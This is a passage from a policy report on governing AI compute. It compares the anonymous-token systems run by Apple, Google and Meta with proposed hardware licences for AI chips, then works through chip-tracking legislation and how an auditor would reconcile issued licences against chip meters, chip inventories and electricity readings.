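Tying a credential to hardware is easier when privacy matters less, as with Petrie's chip licences, but it doesn't control who benefits from the work. Zhou and colleagues warn that somebody could buy inexpensive Macs and resell their access as a general AI service. A licensed data centre could likewise use a genuine licence on the right chip to run a job for a developer that had failed its KYC check, without transferring the licence or the chip.

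### Google lets other companies check its tokens

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 (Yagnik, 2025). It lets Pixel phones use Gemini models in the cloud for jobs such as summarising recordings, while keeping the data private even from Google.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, which took 100 person-days. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes how a phone gets access. The phone sends Google's issuance server a blinded token, along with proof that the phone is genuine, based on a digital certificate the manufacturer built into it. The server checks the certificate, confirms that the phone hasn't requested too many signatures, and signs the token. The phone then unblinds the token and presents it to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. If the token is valid, the relay connects the phone to Google, and the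 phone repeats the exchange to get another token for its session with the AI server. Each prompt requires a new session.

Google therefore counts at issuance, where it can see which device is asking, as Chaum's bank could.

The relay's role is more useful as a model for compute. Cloudflare and Fastly can check blind RSA tokens without Google's help. They could also count the tokens they accept, and someone could compare the total with Google's issuance records, which is the kind of check Taler's auditor makes. Anderson and colleagues don't mention this comparison, but a compute authority could require it and have cloud providers report how many credentials they accepted.

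#### Weaknesses in the device check

The reviewers recorded eleven findings, none of which they rated above medium risk. Several concern the proof that a phone is genuine:

- A malicious app could use up a phone's quota and lock out its owner.
- Someone who extracted a phone's built-in keys could send as many requests as they liked.
- Someone who stole a manufacturer's signing certificate could invent phones that Google would accept. Google could revoke the certificate, but might lock out real phones that depended on it.

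The reviewers thought that attacking the keys would not be worth the effort. That judgement depends on what an attacker would gain, which here is free use of a phone assistant. Access to a restricted training cluster would justify far more effort.

They gave a medium rating to the risk that Google could identify users by matching the times of their token requests and AI requests. People who regularly send unusually large requests would also stand out. Google answered that the service has enough users to make such matching difficult. Frontier developers wouldn't have this protection, because very few organisations ask for compute on their scale.

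### Meta lets another company hand out its keys

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, which makes it hard to offer AI features that need to read them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced a system for sending messages to an AI model inside a trusted execution environment, for example to summarise an unread group chat.

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains the credentials. The app gets a limited-use credential from Meta's Anonymous Credential Service. It then sends a request through a relay run by Fastly to Meta's gateway, which checks the credential and chooses a server. The credentials limit how much each user can send and keep out anyone who isn't an authorised WhatsApp user. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes the same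 credentials in a later Meta product.

Fastly also distributes the public keys for the credentials and for encrypting requests, so Meta would need Fastly's help to single out one customer by giving them a unique key.

An earlier version of the system lacked part of this protection. NCC Group reviewed it for Meta in the first half of 2025, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) reported that Meta was serving the encryption keys itself, which could have let it send users malicious keys. Meta fixed this and 15 of the other 20 findings. Users still have to trust Meta not to collude with Fastly, or with Cloudflare, which keeps the public log of Meta's software.

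According to the white paper, once the system has chosen a server, some features bypass the relay and send their encrypted requests directly to that server, which can reveal the user's network address to Meta. Meta says it still chooses the server without knowing who the user is.

### Could an outsider count the tokens?

The three companies publish a good deal about their software, but none of their documents describes a public count of tokens issued or redeemed.

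| System | Who issues tokens | Who redeems them | What the issuer limits | Can outsiders check how many it issued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple, in two stages | Apple's gateway | Single-use tokens for each longer-lived token | No public count. The public log covers server software |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google | Cloudflare or Fastly for the connection, Google for the AI session | Signing requests from each device | No public count, though the relays could count the tokens they accept |
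| Meta's Private Processing | Meta | Meta's gateway | Uses of each credential | No public count. Cloudflare's log covers software |

Apple's log lists all the code that runs on its AI servers, and devices refuse to send data to a server whose software isn't listed. But Apple says its gateways run outside this protected group, so the log doesn't cover the software that decides whether to accept a token. Google publishes fingerprints of its server programs. But when Anderson and colleagues did their review, only Google and auditors it admitted could verify whether anyone had compromised the system.

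Apple has since extended its service to Google Cloud machines with NVIDIA chips, where it runs its most demanding requests, according to its announcement *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026). Apple keeps control of the software and maintains a ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the system. It can add entries to the ledger but can't change old ones without detection. The announcement doesn't mention a similar ledger for tokens. EY's independent audit report, *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), covers how Apple prepares its servers for use but not how it issues tokens.

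These gaps make sense because the companies want to convince users that nobody can read their messages, and a user has no reason to care whether Apple issued 50 tokens or 60. Outsiders trying to hold a compute authority accountable, however, would need to know how many tokens it had issued.

A compute authority could use the companies' methods by running its signing software inside a trusted execution environment and publishing the code. Outsiders could then use attestation to confirm that the software counts every signature and stops at the cap. This is an inference from how the companies protect their AI servers, and it would work only if no copy of the signing key existed outside that environment. It would also depend on the hardware, and Bakos Lang and colleagues note that the technologies behind Meta's system are fairly new and have "imperfect track records".

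### From phone requests to frontier compute

The amounts of compute involved are very different. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per text token for each of its internal numbers. Suppose a model has 100 billion of these numbers and a user's daily quota is 5 million text tokens. The most that the user can consume in a day is:

5 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^18 FLOP

Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take the full daily quotas of ten million such users. They still could not train a model this way, because the services only answer prompts. An error of a few hundred requests is trivial here, so the companies can tolerate looser counting than a compute regulator could.

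The issuers' incentives differ too. Apple, Google and Meta issue tokens for services they run themselves, with other companies in supporting roles. If one of them issued too many tokens, its own servers would have to handle the extra work, so it has a good reason to keep count. A compute regulator that issued too many would not have to handle that work. The success of these services is therefore evidence that the cryptography works for very large numbers of people, but it provides little evidence about whether an issuer that could gain from issuing extra tokens would stay honest.

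The companies can also use their own chips without a token. Google and Meta both train large models, and these systems don't limit how much compute they use for it. The prepaid API credits that Crapis and Buterin propose would leave the same gap, because the company that owns the chips decides when to require a token. Limiting a frontier developer's total compute would require chips that don't run without a credential, even for their owner.

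## How could AI chips require a signed licence before they compute?

In January 2024 two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, proposed offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops or slows down unless its owner keeps supplying it with signed licences. The chip checks each licence itself, so it doesn't need a network connection.

When the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips in October 2023, it invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and said that chips with such hardware could be exempt from some of the controls. Ordinary controls are hard to enforce once a chip has left the country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors,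 and then shipped them to China. If those chips had needed a new licence every week, their new owners would have had to keep lying to the regulator to use them.

A chip that runs out of licences could slow down instead of stopping completely. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives a similar example that is already on sale, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain features of an Intel chip. Those licences only protect Intel's revenue, though, and a compute licence would have to resist people with much more to gain from bypassing it.

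### A licence checked by firmware

Petrie's 2024 design would add licensing to existing chips by changing their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Whenever the chip starts up or finishes an allowance, it looks in its memory for a new licence and checks that:

- the device number in the licence is its own
- the licence number is higher than any it has used before
- the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative
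- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does not compute. If one passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and only then adds the allowance to its meter. If the power fails between these two steps, the owner loses the licence, but if the order were reversed, the chip could accept the same licence again.

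The example allowance of 10^15 clock cycles would last about a week on NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip that Petrie discusses. The exact time varies because the H100 doesn't run at one fixed speed. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a realistic speed, the licence would last 6.8 days, and at 1.4 billion it would last 8.3 days. The chip's fastest version can reach about 1.98 billion cycles a second, which would use up the licence in 5.8 days.

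Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track how long a chip has been in use, a quantity that is easy to write rules about. But they measure work poorly, since a chip's clock usually keeps running while the chip waits for data, and the number of FLOP per cycle depends on the job. RAND's report considered metering arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips and energy instead. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts several of these, but engineers built the counters for debugging, so the counters offer little protection against an owner who wants a lower reading.

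A check that the amount was reasonable would have stopped Paxos from minting 300 trillion tokens. Similarly, a regulator who typed six extra zeros into the example licence would give one chip about 19,000 years of use, unless the allowance was also checked. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, has the hardware enforce a maximum that no licence can exceed, even with a valid signature. This limits the damage from any one licence, but not the number of licences a regulator can sign.

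### Reuse, transfer and hoarding

Petrie's chip only has to store the highest licence number it has used, whereas a bank's list of spent coins has to include every serial number because coins come back in any order. Once the chip has used licence 8, it rejects 8 and everything below it, including a licence 7 that the owner never loaded. Owners have to use their licences in order or lose any they skip.

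The chip must keep that number in memory that its owner can't rewrite, and such memory may be limited. Petrie suggests using the kind of one-way counter that already stops chips from loading old firmware. It's made of microscopic fuses that can each be blown only once, and a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence blows one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses can use 100 licences, so one-week licences would run out in less than two years. To last five years, each licence would have to cover about 2.6 weeks, so a chip could keep running for longer after the regulator refused to renew its licence.

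If licences worked on any chip, a chip's own record of used licences couldn't stop someone from reusing one on another chip, just as a shop's own list of spent coins can't protect it from coins already spent elsewhere. Tying each licence to a chip's device number solves this as long as the owner can't change the number, since chips with the same number would all accept the same licence.

A licence that contains a device number works only on that chip, much as a cheque made out to one person can be cashed only by them. The owner can't sell the licence, which is what the regulator wants, but also can't move it to a replacement if the chip breaks. The regulator must know the number of every chip it licenses, so it learns how many chips each owner has and roughly how much they use them. Chaum's bank did not learn comparable details about how its customers spent their coins.

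Hoarding is a bigger problem for compute than for money. A stablecoin issuer with full reserves has no reason to mind if someone keeps tokens for ten years. But a developer with a hoard of compute licences can keep using its chips after a regulator orders it to stop. Petrie's example licence has no expiry date, and a chip could enforce an expiry date only if it had a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

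Petrie instead relies on attestation to prove that a chip has used its licences. Suppose the regulator sends four one-week licences at a time, and sends the next four only once the chip has started its last one. If the regulator then stops issuing licences, no chip has more than five weeks of running time left. The owner could still switch the chip off and save most of that time for later, so proof of use limits how much running time an owner can hoard, but not for how long. Some planned central bank currencies similarly cap how much money each person may hold.

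### What the owner must not be able to change

The design fails completely if an owner can load firmware that doesn't check for licences. Many chips already verify that their firmware carries the manufacturer's signature before they start. They also need rollback protection, which blocks firmware older than a stored minimum version. Otherwise an owner could reinstall the firmware from before licence checks were added, which is also signed. NVIDIA's public documents indicate that the H100 has both protections, but Petrie couldn't tell how much secure memory the chip has left for recording licences.

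The manufacturer's signing key is therefore as important as the regulator's. It corresponds to the key that can replace the code of Circle's stablecoin contract. A thief could use the regulator's key to forge licences, or the manufacturer's key to sign firmware that lets chips compute without one. The manufacturer could also create this problem by mistake, since a chip will keep accepting flawed firmware with a valid signature until its owner installs a newer version and raises the minimum version stored on the chip. Petrie recommends that the manufacturer test every release thoroughly and that outside experts review the design.

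The meter and the mechanism that halts the chip also need protection. Petrie suggests taking several meter readings and having the chip discard its remaining allowance if they disagree. The chip must also check the meter as part of an operation that it performs often and that is hard to switch off.

Each chip still depends on a few components that its owner can physically reach. Petrie expects a successful hardware attack to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Inspectors could make surprise visits to look for signs of tampering and confirm that chips are where they should be.

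### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or passing data in the right direction. It works as follows:

1. The block generates a long random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner.
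2. The authoriser signs that challenge and sends back the signature, which is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuitry.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one for each operation it performs, and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

The allowance also starts at zero every time the chip powers on. Petrie compares this to a deadman's switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go. If the chip stops by default, the regulator doesn't have to do anything to shut it down. An "off" signal might not reach a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

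The blocks don't need a list of used licences because each licence answers one challenge, and the next challenge will be different. A challenge is 128 bits long. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block gets two licences a day for five years. They will use about 3.65 × 10^13 challenges, and the chance that a new one matches any of them is:

3.65 × 10^13 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 10^−25

(The note behind Petrie's calculation lists 1,000 blocks per chip, but its total matches 10,000.) Even the chance of any repeat during those five years is only about two in a trillion. This depends on the numbers being truly random, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block.

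#### Does it fit?

The largest part of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The arithmetic is right, but it gives the blocks' share of the chip's transistors, not of its area. The two shares are equal only if the blocks are packed as tightly as the rest of the chip. The figure also leaves out the wiring that carries challenges and licences. Petrie acknowledges that placing thousands of extra circuits, even small ones, could complicate the physical design.

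#### Strength in numbers, with conditions

Someone trying to use a chip without a licence would have to disable most of its blocks without breaking the operations that they control. Suppose, very generously, that an attacker had a 99.9% chance of getting past any one block without damaging the chip. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting past all 10,000 would be:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

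The calculation is worth little if the failures are not independent, as with five signing keys on one administrator's machines. Ten thousand identical blocks would share any design mistake. Petrie therefore proposes putting several different kinds of block on each chip, having auditors check that no route through the chip avoids them, and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

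Using so many blocks also gives honest owners more ways to be locked out. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1% of chips would lose at least one, or about 1,000 chips a year in a cluster of 100,000. Petrie expects the testing that works for other parts of a chip to work for security blocks too, but the failure rate would have to be extremely low.

### Closer to a card than to cash

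When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal requests the bank's approval, which is valid only for that payment. With cash, the bank issues the money in advance and cannot control when or where the customer spends it. A challenge-based licence resembles the card payment, although the comparison is an inference. The security block corresponds to the terminal, and the challenge corresponds to the information that identifies the payment.

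A security block reverses the usual order for a token. Chaum's bank minted a coin and the customer redeemed it later, whereas here the request to redeem comes first and the authoriser issues the licence in reply. That leaves hardly any time for anyone to steal, sell or save the licence. Petrie's 2024 licence falls between cash and a card, because the owner can hold it in advance but can use it on only one chip.

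Owners could still try to build up a reserve by requesting several licences early, because each licence adds to the allowance already in the block. The authoriser would see those requests and could refuse them. Any reserve would also disappear when the chip lost power, so a halt would take effect quickly without the proof of use that Petrie's earlier design requires.

The disadvantages are also similar to those of a card. An authority that renews licences every day would know when an owner's chips were running, just as a bank that approves every payment knows when its customers are shopping. It wouldn't see the work itself, but the timing alone could be revealing for a frontier developer. Licences issued in monthly batches would reveal much less but take longer to run out in an emergency.

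If the licensing authority became unreachable, chips would stop as their allowances ran out, much as shops can't take cards when a bank's network fails. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days and planning other ways to deliver licences, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. A longer licence gives the operator time to repair the network, but it doesn't help after a power cut, because every block restarts with an allowance of zero and the data centre can't resume work until new licences arrive.

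Renewing licences twice a day for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would also require about 230,000 signatures a second. Ordinary servers could produce them, but a quorum of officials couldn't approve them one by one, so the officials would have to approve an overall limit for the servers, as in the compromise suggested for Resolv. A hash tree like Sander and Ta-Shma's might let one signature cover a whole chip, if each block had enough circuitry to check its place in the tree.

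Some AI developers keep their most sensitive data centres off the internet, and may not want chips sending out random numbers that nobody can inspect for hidden data. Petrie estimates that these numbers would total about 10 kilobytes. With 10,000 blocks and 16-byte challenges, the total would be 160 kilobytes per chip for each renewal.

#### Whose challenge is it?

A payment card contains a secret key that helps the bank confirm which card is paying. The blocks in Petrie's main design contain no secrets for a thief to extract, but the authoriser can't tell from a random challenge which chip produced it. The authoriser could sign challenges from an approved customer without realising that they came from a smuggled chip. To prevent this, it would need a separate attestation that ties the challenges to a registered chip. Petrie treats the decision about whom to authorise as out of scope.

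Petrie also sketches a version in which each block shares a secret key with the authoriser. If every block has a different key, a licence made with one key works only in that block, so the licence is tied to a known chip. The authoriser would then have to protect an enormous list of secrets. Outside inspectors couldn't check the licences without those secrets, which is also a drawback of the shorter kind of Privacy Pass token.

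| Risk | Usual payment control | Firmware licence (2024) | Challenge-based licence (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using it twice | List of spent tokens | One-way counter on each chip | A new random challenge each time |
| Passing it to someone else | None for cash, while a card draws on a named account | Device number inside the licence | Works in one block, but the authoriser needs proof of which chip that is |
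| Hoarding | Expiry dates or caps on holdings | Proof that the chip has used its earlier licences | Limits on early requests, and loss of the allowance at power-off |
| Issuer learning too much | Blind signatures for e-cash, none for cards | Issuer sees each batch and the chips it is for | Issuer sees each renewal, and so when chips are running |

### Locks that nobody can change

Wiring the public key into a chip prevents an attacker from replacing it, but also prevents the regulator from doing so. Taler's issuer can revoke a stolen key and refund honest users, but a security block would keep accepting licences made with a stolen key for as long as the chip worked. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects fewer of them, and requiring a quorum to use each key. Losing a key would be just as serious, because the chips that depended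 on it would never run again. The authoriser would need to keep backups in several places and protect them from theft too.

The signature scheme is just as permanent. The main design uses ECDSA, a common scheme that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. A stablecoin issuer can change its scheme by installing new software. For chips, Ansari relays an industry group's warning that hardware needs replacing when the cryptography built into it becomes obsolete. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this concern more pressing.

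Petrie's answer is to combine blocks that rely on different assumptions. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures, some would use shared secret keys, and some would use no cryptography at all. A block of this last kind contains 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each challenge picks out 50 of them, and a valid licence has to state their values. If the block receives 100 licences over five years, they reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone who had recorded them all would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50. With a one-second delay for each attempt, trying every combination would take:

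2^25 seconds ≈ 1.06 years

That would unlock one block. The protection is modest compared with that of a normal signature, but it doesn't depend on any mathematical problem staying hard. These blocks would need monthly instead of daily renewals to keep the number of licences low, so a halt would take longer to enforce.

### Licences for particular jobs

Both of Petrie's designs control whether a chip can work at all. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three colleagues, describes a system that could require a licence only for certain actions, such as a very large training run by a developer that had passed an audit. A separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure would monitor the AI chip's instructions and data. Most of the system's rules would be the same for everyone, but licences would not, because the authority can refuse to renew one over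 something a developer did elsewhere, which the hardware can't detect.

This is closer to how regulators usually work, because it would leave ordinary computing alone. But the hardware would have to recognise which jobs need a licence, while Petrie's meters only have to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers going further by having a verifier approve and sign each job. It warns that the verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms to judge what it was signing. That would not suit an issuer that must not see how its licences are used.

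### What exists and what is only on paper

Many of the parts are on sale, but no manufacturer appears to have built them into a working licence system for AI chips.

| Component | Status | Estimates and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware, rollback protection and attestation | In chips on sale | CNAS says they need significant hardening against well-funded attackers |
| Licences that unlock chip features | Intel sells them | Available now, for commercial purposes |
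| Software that checks a chip's location | NVIDIA has deployed a version | Ansari rated the general method near-term in April 2026 |
| Firmware-based compute licences | Design only | Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version |
| Security blocks and secure FLOP meters | Design only | Ansari says they require R&D |
| Approval of individual jobs | Proposal | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to five years |
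| Training runs that need signatures from several parties | Proposal | Ansari calls it speculative |

In Ansari's ratings, "requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie's six-month estimate for the firmware version is much shorter than the other estimates because it covers only development by a willing manufacturer. Chips already in use would also need the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law where possible, or otherwise making it a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips.

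Building licences into hardware would take longer. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years. If manufacturers started in January 2027 and the chips then took four years to spread, they would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Petrie cites an estimate that helps explain the four-year wait: the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years after licensed chips went on sale, the total would grow about 28-fold, and the older chips would provide less than 4% of it. Those older chips would still have as much computing power as all NVIDIA chips had when licensed chips went on sale, less whatever had worn out. A developer that bought enough chips beforehand could keep using them without a licence.

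How secure the chips need to be depends on who might attack them. Petrie's main goal for the security blocks is to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a country that can examine its chips openly, and may have helped to make them, is a more ambitious goal. Ansari argues that international agreements don't require tampering to be impossible, as long as inspectors can reliably detect it, as nuclear inspectors do. That standard would suit a licence scheme better where inspectors can visit the chips than where smugglers have hidden them.

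#### What NVIDIA and Congress are doing

In the United States, the debate has moved towards tracking chips instead of licensing their use. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, was planning a bill to track chips after their sale and to stop them from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. Foster later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which focuses on tracking.

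A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in November Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill. Within a year of the Act becoming law, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The definition includes periodic audits at the buyer's site as well as software and hardware, so the Commerce Department could enforce the Act without requiring any change to the chips.

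The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Even if Foster's account is accurate, it concerns only tracking, and a chip that can report its location doesn't necessarily have a secure meter or a reliable way to stop itself.

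NVIDIA has since gone further with tracking than it had publicly promised. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* described the location feature as optional software. By late November 2026, NVIDIA was requiring companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use the tool to prove where their chips were, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. NVIDIA's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company had deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he also concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone and asks government and industry to work together.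 The testimony doesn't mention compute licences or any way to switch off a smuggled chip.

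## Can issued licences be reconciled with the compute actually used?

An auditor checking a stablecoin compares the tokens issued with the dollars held in reserve. For chip licences, which are signed files, the comparison is with work the chips have already finished. That work leaves only indirect evidence, such as the chips' own meter readings and the electricity they drew. The auditor also has to choose a unit for measuring both licences and work before comparing them.

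### What should a licence count?

| Unit | What it measures | How easy it is to meter | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Calls to an AI service | Easy, because the service receives every one | The size of each request, and all training |
| Chip-hours | Time that a chip is in use | Easy, because cloud providers already bill by it | How fast the chip is and how hard it works |
| Clock cycles | Ticks of the chip's clock | Fairly easy, because every AI chip can count them | Time the chip spends waiting for data |
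| FLOP | Arithmetic | Hard, because secure FLOP meters are still only designs | Whether the arithmetic was new or repeated |

Requests vary far too much in size to be a useful unit for measuring frontier compute. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP to process a request of 100 text tokens and 2 × 10^16 FLOP to process one of 100,000.

Chip-hours are the most practical unit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests counting them with an electricity meter on each server's power supply, plus cameras and tamper-evident packaging. But a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical peak performance that it achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90%, so two chips in use for the same hour may do very different amounts of work.

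FLOP come closest to what the EU and California regulate, but there are two ways to count them. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Model FLOP exclude these repeated calculations, while hardware FLOP include every calculation the chip performs.

The compute a licence covers and the compute a chip records can differ by a third for the same training run, depending on whether repeated calculations count. Each training step has a forward pass, which produces the model's answer, and a backward pass, which works out how to improve it. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). If the forward pass is one unit of work, a step takes three units, or four if the chip repeats the whole forward pass. With that repetition, a run of 10^26 model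 FLOP, which exclude repeated work, would need 1.33 × 10^26 hardware FLOP, which include it. A licence would have to specify which count it used, and hardware FLOP seem the better choice because a meter on a chip can't distinguish repeated calculations from new ones.

### One training run in week-long licences

Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. That is 40% of a peak of 10^15, roughly what NVIDIA's H100 can reach with 16-bit numbers. The run takes:

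10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

About 29,000 chips could finish the training run in 100 days. That is 2.9 million chip-days, or about 413,000 week-long licences. But each chip needs 15 whole licences to cover 100 days, so the developer would request about 434,000. The five spare days per chip would allow another 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, half the EU's threshold.

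The number of licences depends heavily on utilisation and the number format. Chips can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but with some loss of precision.

| Utilisation and format | Chip-days | Week-long licences | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 16-bit | 5.8 million | 827,000 | 57,900 |
| 40%, 16-bit | 2.9 million | 413,000 | 28,900 |
| 50%, 16-bit | 2.3 million | 331,000 | 23,100 |
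| 40%, 8-bit | 1.4 million | 207,000 | 14,500 |

In 2024 *Governing Through the Cloud* gave a much higher estimate for a run of this size: about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, or 5.4 million chip-days. Those figures imply a peak of 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. With the peak of 10^15 used here, the run would need about 38,000 chips for the same period and utilisation.

To guarantee that nobody exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a regulator would have to assume close to the worst case, such as 90% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. It could then issue only about 92,000 week-long licences. A developer working at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers would use these up after 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the limit. If the regulator instead issued 413,000, a developer that switched to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation could do twice the permitted work. Time-based licences are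 simple to check, but they can set only a rough cap on FLOP.

### Installed chips in place of a reserve

For compute, the nearest equivalent to a stablecoin's reserve is the work that installed chips could do, though this is an inference from the stablecoin rule:

chip-weeks licensed for a period ≤ installed chips × weeks in the period

Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips. If its issuer signs licences for 130,000 chip-weeks of use in a single week, something must be wrong, because the registered chips can supply at most 100,000. An automatic check could refuse the excess.

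Checking licences against installed chips would not enforce a cap set below the country's capacity. Suppose the regulator allows 60,000 chip-weeks each week and the issuer signs licences for 75,000. If the country has enough chips to cover every licence, the backing looks sound. But the extra 15,000 chip-weeks allow about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP a week at the rate above, which adds up to 10^26 FLOP in 28 weeks. Installed capacity also grows whenever somebody switches on new chips, whether or not the regulator wants more computation.

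Unused chip time cannot be saved for later, whereas dollars held in a reserve remain available. Each licence should therefore specify the period it covers, or unused licences will pile up and compete for later capacity.

Issuing too many compute licences also doesn't make the issuer insolvent. A stablecoin issuer that mints too many tokens eventually runs out of money, and some holders lose theirs. In Petrie's scheme the licence holder already owns the chip, so the issuer owes nothing and can't suffer a run. Because nobody loses money when the issuer exceeds its cap, someone has to check for excess licences. Vouchers for data-centre time are different, because holders of surplus vouchers would find no chips free.

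### An audit with four records

*Governing Through the Cloud* uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer has consumed. Baker and colleagues extend it to checking that the work an operator declares adds up to the total work its chips did. Adding licences to that check is this report's inference. The auditor would compare the issuer's licence records with on-chip meter readings, a chip inventory, and electricity readings.

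Suppose a data centre has 10,000 registered chips, and the audit covers four weeks. The issuer's books show 32,000 week-long licences issued, of which 2,000 are still outstanding and chips have redeemed the other 30,000. A working chip draws 700 watts and an idle one 100 watts, so a chip uses 117.6 kilowatt-hours in a week of work and 16.8 in a week of idling. The auditor should expect:

30,000 × 117.6 + 10,000 × 16.8 ≈ 3.70 million kWh

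That figure covers only the chips, without cooling or other equipment. Here is how the four records would look if everything were in order, and in four cases where something is wrong:

| Case | Redeemed, per issuer | Chip-weeks on meters | Chips found | Million kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in order | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3.70 |
| 3,000 unrecorded redemptions | 30,000 | 33,000 | 10,000 | 4.00 |
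| 2,000 unregistered chips | 30,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 | 4.64 |
| Licensed chips idle for 5,000 chip-weeks | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3.19 |
| Falsely claimed repeated computation | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3.70 |

When the meters show 3,000 more chip-weeks than the issuer's books, and electricity use matches the meter readings, the chips did the extra work. A log of licence numbers on each chip would show whether the issuer left licences out of its books or chips accepted some licences twice, but Petrie's chip doesn't keep such a log.

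#### Unregistered chips

Unregistered chips need no licence and have no meter that reports to anyone, so the issuer's books match the meter readings exactly even when these chips are running. Their use does show up in electricity consumption, where the extra 0.94 million kWh corresponds to 8,000 chip-weeks, or about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Electricity use alone wouldn't prove where the work happened. All 10,000 registered chips working for the full four weeks would have drawn 4.70 million kWh, so a reading of 4.64 million could mean that registered chips were running with faulty meters. The auditor therefore has to count the chips on site.

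*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, would also have inspectors check the building against its design, monitor its entrances, and return at random and when they suspect something. They see electricity data as a good way to find undeclared data centres, though readings for a whole site reveal very little about what the chips are computing.

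#### Idle chips with licences

A meter that counts clock cycles could record a full week of work for a chip that sat idle. In the table, 5,000 such chip-weeks put the site's electricity use about half a million kWh below what the recorded work would require.

An idle chip is harmless by itself and can be idle for many innocent reasons. Harack and colleagues suggest that a late request for a new licence could trigger an inspection, but they caution that AI chips often break down, so losing contact with one isn't reliable evidence of tampering.

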